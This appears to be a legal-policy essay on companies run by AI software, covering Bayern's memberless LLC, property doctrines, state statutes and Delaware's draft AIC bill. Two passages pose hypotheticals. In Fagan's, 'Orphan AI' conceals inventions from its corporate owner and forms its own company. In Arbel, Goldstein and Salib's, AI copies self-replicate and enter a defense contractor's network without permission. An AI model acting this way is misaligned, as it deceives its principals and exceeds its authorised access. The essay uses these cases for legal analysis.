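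Some critics object that taking orders from software, or bargaining with it, is undignified. Bayern doubts that working for an AI would be less dignified than working for a modern corporation, and remarks that an automated phone menu is not obviously more dehumanizing than some workplace meetings. That seems fair as a description of everyday work, but it is less reassuring to an employee who has suffered from an unfair rule. In a corporation, the employee can try to persuade someone to change the rule, whereas a founder may have created a memberless company precisely so that nobody could change its rules. The operating agreement could appoint a person to hear complaints, but this would weaken the commitment to fixed rules.

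The algorithmic charity raises an older worry about what lawyers call dead-hand control, in which people dictate what happens to their property after they die. Bayern quotes Alexander Pope's joke about the rich who "Die, and endow a College or a Cat". Property law has several limits on this control, including the rule against perpetuities. In its traditional form, the rule voids a future interest in property if it might take effect more than 21 years after the deaths of all the relevant people who were alive when it was created. But an LLC can last forever and own the property itself, so founders can direct how the property is used after their death without creating such an interest.

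Bayern accepts that dead-hand control may be a problem. He would have legislatures address it directly in the company statutes instead of relying on property doctrines, which he considers overcomplicated and incomplete. This would be clearer, but until legislatures act, founders can still use the company to get around the old limits. LoPucki points out that a dead founder's wishes may be much worse than a grant program. His examples are software that manipulates the founder's descendants in ways the law forbids and software that promotes the founder's racial prejudices.

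### Wrongs that depend on intent

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. A person commits fraud, for instance, by making a false statement to get someone to rely on it, while knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. Courts usually attribute to a company the knowledge and intentions of its managers and employees. If software makes all the decisions, there may be no person whose knowledge or intentions a court can attribute to the company.

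Bayern concludes that private law should pay much less attention to intent, and calls this the most important implication of autonomous organizations. The book's chapter on limits applies the point to torts, contracts and punishment. In tort, Bayern treats knowledge or recklessness as sufficient for intent, which makes intent easier to assess when software runs an organization. If a storage company run by software told customers that their files were safe while its own records showed that the backups had failed, a court could compare the statement with the records without deciding whether the software meant to deceive anyone.

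Contract disputes can depend on similar questions. Suppose a seller's program mistakenly lists the $350,000 house at $35,000, and the robot's company accepts immediately. A court would ordinarily ask whether the buyer realized the price was wrong. It could instead ask whether a reasonable buyer would have realized it, a test that courts already use for humans.

Punishment is harder to adapt because many crimes require intent. Punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, often require it too. LoPucki describes a founder who tells an algorithm to maximize financial return, lets it choose the method and gives up control. If the algorithm then directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and may have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessly launching the algorithm. Putting less emphasis on intent in private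 law would help victims get compensation from the company, but would not make the founder easier to convict.

### When the software drifts

A company that nobody can change may also stop serving its purpose. The charity's donor might choose criteria based on features that good proposals have today, but applicants could learn to imitate those features. The software's rules would then require it to fund the imitations. Bayern calls the growing gap between an agreement and its circumstances "drift", and considers it a real problem that company law has never dealt with comprehensively.

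Bayern thinks courts could draw on the case law on small corporations, where they have protected shareholders' reasonable expectations even when the corporate documents did not. This case law is harder to apply to a company without members, because a court would first have to decide whether to protect the expectations of the founder, the customers or the people the company was meant to benefit.

The book also discusses judicial dissolution and reformation. Reformation lets a court correct a written instrument that doesn't express what its makers meant. It normally deals with mistakes made at the time of writing, such as a wrong figure in a contract. The donor's instructions may have matched exactly what the donor meant and become unsuitable only later, so a judge would have to extend the doctrine to rewrite them.

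A memberless company can be dissolved without repairing its agreement, but someone has to request the dissolution, and the company has no members to do so. An operating agreement may specify its own causes of dissolution, so a founder can name an outsider whose decision will dissolve the company. The donor would then have to trust that outsider not to close the charity for bad reasons.

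## AI agents, assets and new laws, 2021 to 2026

Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, as an experiment in how much of a retail business software can manage. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Luna decides on stock and prices, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. American law treats the software as an instrument, so the takings, the stock and the employment contracts belong to the person or company Luna acts for, not to Luna. Keeping the money in a crypto wallet would not change this, because controlling the wallet's private key is not legal ownership.

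This answer works as long as an identifiable person is responsible for the agent. It is harder to apply when an agent starts a business that nobody asked for, or when nobody can find the person who launched it.

### The orphan's company

AI agents can create other agents without any human telling them to. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that nobody owns these new agents, though he thought this would be bad policy because people could renounce an AI, keep using its services and pay no tax on its earnings. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026), a law professor in Houston, replies that ordinary property law can supply an owner.

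Fagan imagines a corporation, Parent, Inc., that builds a program called Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents and suggest inventions to fill them. Parent also gives it a general instruction to make a profit. Orphan AI finds some inventions that nobody has applied to patent, keeps them from Parent, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells diagnostic software based on them. The new company makes a lot of money.

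Fagan assigns the company to Parent through accession, a doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most prominently connected to, as a calf goes to the owner of the cow and interest to the owner of the principal. The closest analogy is goods that two people have mixed together, which go to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but it could not have existed without Parent, so Fagan ranks Parent's contribution higher. Courts could also hold Parent strictly liable for harm that Orphan AI causes, even if Parent could not have foreseen it.

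The ranking is open to question, because an indispensable input is not always the more valuable one. Fagan concedes that the law could assign a higher value to Orphan AI's work, and that which connections count as prominent depends on social norms. Accession is a sensible proposal for such cases, but courts have not yet applied it to them.

If nobody can trace the software to a creator, Fagan would look first at where it runs. Software on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively would go to that user. Software in a commercial cloud would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. If taking custody cost more than the software was worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

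Fagan is cautious about whether Orphan, Inc. could exist. In a footnote, Fagan treats the model LLC act's 90-day limit as a default rule, much as Bayern does. But the main text calls companies without human managers or owners "likely prohibited", and Fagan continues the hypothetical only by assuming that legislatures have changed the law.

Bayern's scheme also fits awkwardly into Fagan's categories. The founder transfers the code and equipment to the LLC before leaving, so the company owns the software but has no owner itself. A stranger who decrypted the software and took it over would be taking the company's property, unless a court had first decided that the company no longer existed. Accession would favor the founder, who had deliberately given everything up, and would restore the control that the founder had promised not to use.

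### Wyoming, Idaho and Utah

Quinn notes that several states have passed laws for businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 statute lets an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). As enacted, it allowed the founders to have the LLC managed by a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) instead of by its members.

Bayern took the statute as support, and it does support him in accepting that software could manage an LLC. But the legislature did not accept that an LLC could exist without members. The statute also originally required that the smart contracts be updatable and that an organization dissolve if it took no action for a year, which would be a problem for a founder who wanted permanent rules.

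Bayern later argued that company law should stay neutral between technologies. This follows from the earlier claim that an operating agreement can adopt the output of any program. If that is right, a blockchain needs no statute of its own, and people may infer from a special statute that software it doesn't cover has no legal effect.

Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for artificial intelligence and a longer list of other things, including land, bodies of water and plants.

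Neither law mentions companies controlled by software. In Bayern's scheme the LLC is the legal person, and Bayern agrees that the software is not. A court could uphold the company's contract to buy a house without recognizing any right in the program that chose the house. An opponent might answer that a company with no members, run entirely by software, is AI personhood under another name. The opponent would be relying on the purpose of the laws, because there is little support in their wording. In Utah, the opponent would have a stronger argument under the state's LLC statute, which sets a 90-day limit on companies without members.

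Neither law helps officials discover who or what controls a company, which was one of LoPucki's main concerns. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned or substantially controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States and left the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. Under that rule, a founder who forms an American LLC and hands it to software does not have to report anything. Even under the original rules, a company with no owner and no human controller might have had nobody to name.

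### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has proposed a new kind of company for software to run. The Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution the governor signed that July, directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for participants.

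The plan became public a year later in a Fortune magazine article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The article presents the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, as a way to give autonomous software a legal identity that others can sue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes law into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the framework. In 2023, Nay co-wrote an essay in Science arguing, much as Bayern had, that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez now argue that a ban would fail and the activity would move offshore.

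The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a 36-page draft dated June 2. It does not allow the memberless company on which Bayern's scheme depends. An AIC has exactly one member. If it loses that member, it dissolves immediately, and the operating agreement cannot provide otherwise. Bayern based his case for the memberless LLC on the absence of any such prohibition in the model act.

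The company chapter allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware business entity. But every AIC must go through the sandbox, which admits only entities organized in Delaware and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. A person who wanted an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company to own it.

The AI agent is the manager and runs the business. The draft makes it the company's legal agent, so a seller would know that the software's signature could bind the company as buyer. Bayern's scheme leaves this unsettled. The human member still keeps a good deal of power and can choose the agent, change its training and abilities, and dissolve the company at any time. If the agent stops working, the member has to run the business and appoint a new one within 30 days. The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care.

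Under the draft, only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. Public descriptions of the plan have given the software more power than that. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and Spotlight Delaware reports that the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said the measure could allow agents to file lawsuits.

One AIC may not be the member of another, which blocks the simplest form of cross-ownership but may not block a form that mixes company types. An ordinary Delaware LLC could own an AIC and then admit it as the LLC's sole member, after which the founder could leave. The draft does not expressly forbid this, but the officials running the sandbox could refuse the application or revoke the company's authorization.

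| | Zero-member LLC | Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | None after the founder leaves | One member at all times |
| Loss of the last member | On Bayern's reading, the operating agreement can let the company continue | The company dissolves at once, whatever the agreement provides |
| Power to change the software | Nobody has it, unless the agreement names someone | The member has it |
| Money | Whatever the founder leaves in the company | At least a minimum that the Secretary of State sets |
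| Permission | An ordinary filing | Approval by a state committee |
| Notice to outsiders | No special duty | Required before any dealings |
| Duration | Indefinite, if Bayern is right | A test of up to 24 months |

### Supervision and disclosure

A committee with ten voting members decides who may take part. The members are the Secretary of State, who chairs it, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers, two AI specialists and two people the Secretary chooses. Applicants must explain the risks of the test, swear that they can shut the agent down, and submit a plan for winding up. They can also ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. The agency responsible for a rule can veto an exemption from it.

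The Secretary of State can suspend a participant and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds, which include harm to the state's interests. The participant can appeal to the committee, but no further. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is an odd choice, because disputes over an AIC's transactions go to the Court of Chancery and then, on appeal, to the Supreme Court. The draft lets the Chief Justice send a designee.

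Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, that the member has a liability shield, and where to complain. By going ahead, the other party accepts the Court of Chancery as the only forum for a dispute. The public learns much less because, although the agent must record every action it takes, records that participants submit to the state are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

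The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, again excluding individuals. Read literally, the draft keeps consumers out of the trial. Andon Market could not take part, because an AIC could not sell to ordinary shoppers. The drafters may not have intended this, since they took care to preserve consumer-protection law.

### Who pays when the software does harm

Bayern's book proposes that private law pay less attention to intent. Delaware's drafters kept the concept, but their text presumes that an AI agent intends its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that both the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its training and abilities. For a large language model trained on much of the public internet, that could include an enormous number of facts.

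The member is not liable for the company's acts merely because they own it, provided that the company was adequately capitalized at the time. Among other things, the company must have been able to pay its debts as they fell due, held cash at least equal to the official minimum, and had assets greater than its liabilities and that minimum combined. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. Even if the company has enough capital, a member is liable for using it to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, or for allowing business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Willful" includes violations that the member should have known about.

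Critics consider the protection too generous. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) cites Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, who thought the shield was excessive and its justification was undeveloped. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

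The text is less clear than either side suggests. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 satisfies every capital requirement and then does $5 million of damage. The shield applies because the company had enough capital when it acted. But its debts now far exceed its assets, and another section requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Creditors may enforce that duty. On a literal reading, the member might have to cover most of the $5 million. Yet the section on liability protects members from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which section prevails, and therefore whether the shield gives the member much protection.

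Some of the criticism concerns how the plan came about. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the program announced it jointly with the founder of the firm building it. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Another concern is revenue, which LoPucki expected to drive states toward permissive company law. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the formation fees that AICs could add. Each AIC would also owe an annual tax of $1,000.

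On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, which is expected to consider it after returning in January 2027. The bill needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax, and it would expire three years after enactment.

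### One company for many copies

Delaware's draft assumes that people can tell which agent is managing a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that this will be easy. They imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in models from other companies, and together they connect to a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

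The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI actor with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. It argues that the law needs both, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and punishing the owner will not always change what the agent does.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs run but identifiable humans must own. It holds property, makes contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name, and it acts only through a secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract made without the certificate does not bind the company. Any valid act can therefore be traced to the owners, however many copies of the software took part.

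Thick identity is supposed to develop without further regulation. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals would risk losing those resources, so it has a reason to check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that check badly will waste their assets and fail. Those that survive should behave like single actors with stable goals and avoid lawsuits, because paying damages would leave them fewer resources to use.

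The certificate is the more dependable part of the proposal. It would also help with LoPucki's worry about copying, at least for copies that want to do lawful business, since they could not make binding contracts without one. The argument about incentives holds only if competition has time to work and the managers care about the future. An AI that needs its resources for only one harmful act has little to lose. Under the proposal, governments would have to require AI agents to operate through A-corps, because voluntary adoption will not be enough.

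Unlike Bayern's company, A-corps and AICs both keep an owner whom a court can find. The founder therefore loses the power to make a binding promise not to interfere, and that power was Bayern's best reason for removing the owner.

### Fictional persons and legal identity

All three designs give legal personality to a company and leave the software as property. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, question whether this arrangement can last. They compare treating an AI as an object, attaching a fictional legal person to it as the law does with corporations, and recognizing the AI itself through legal identity, as the law does with humans. The law can limit or withdraw a fictional person's rights, but legal identity would bring some rights that the law cannot withdraw, which for humans include due process and freedom from slavery.

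They consider the object category adequate for the systems of 2025. For some advanced future systems, they tentatively favor legal identity because they think it would keep the law more coherent. In their view, fictional personhood would solve some problems but would be neither durable nor fit for the purpose.

Their objection does not affect Bayern's claim about what company law permits, and it matters little if software has no interests. If a future system did have interests, the memberless LLC would protect them poorly. The company would own the software that runs it, and the rights to own property and make contracts would belong to the company rather than the software. If a court dissolved the company, it could order the software sold with the other assets.
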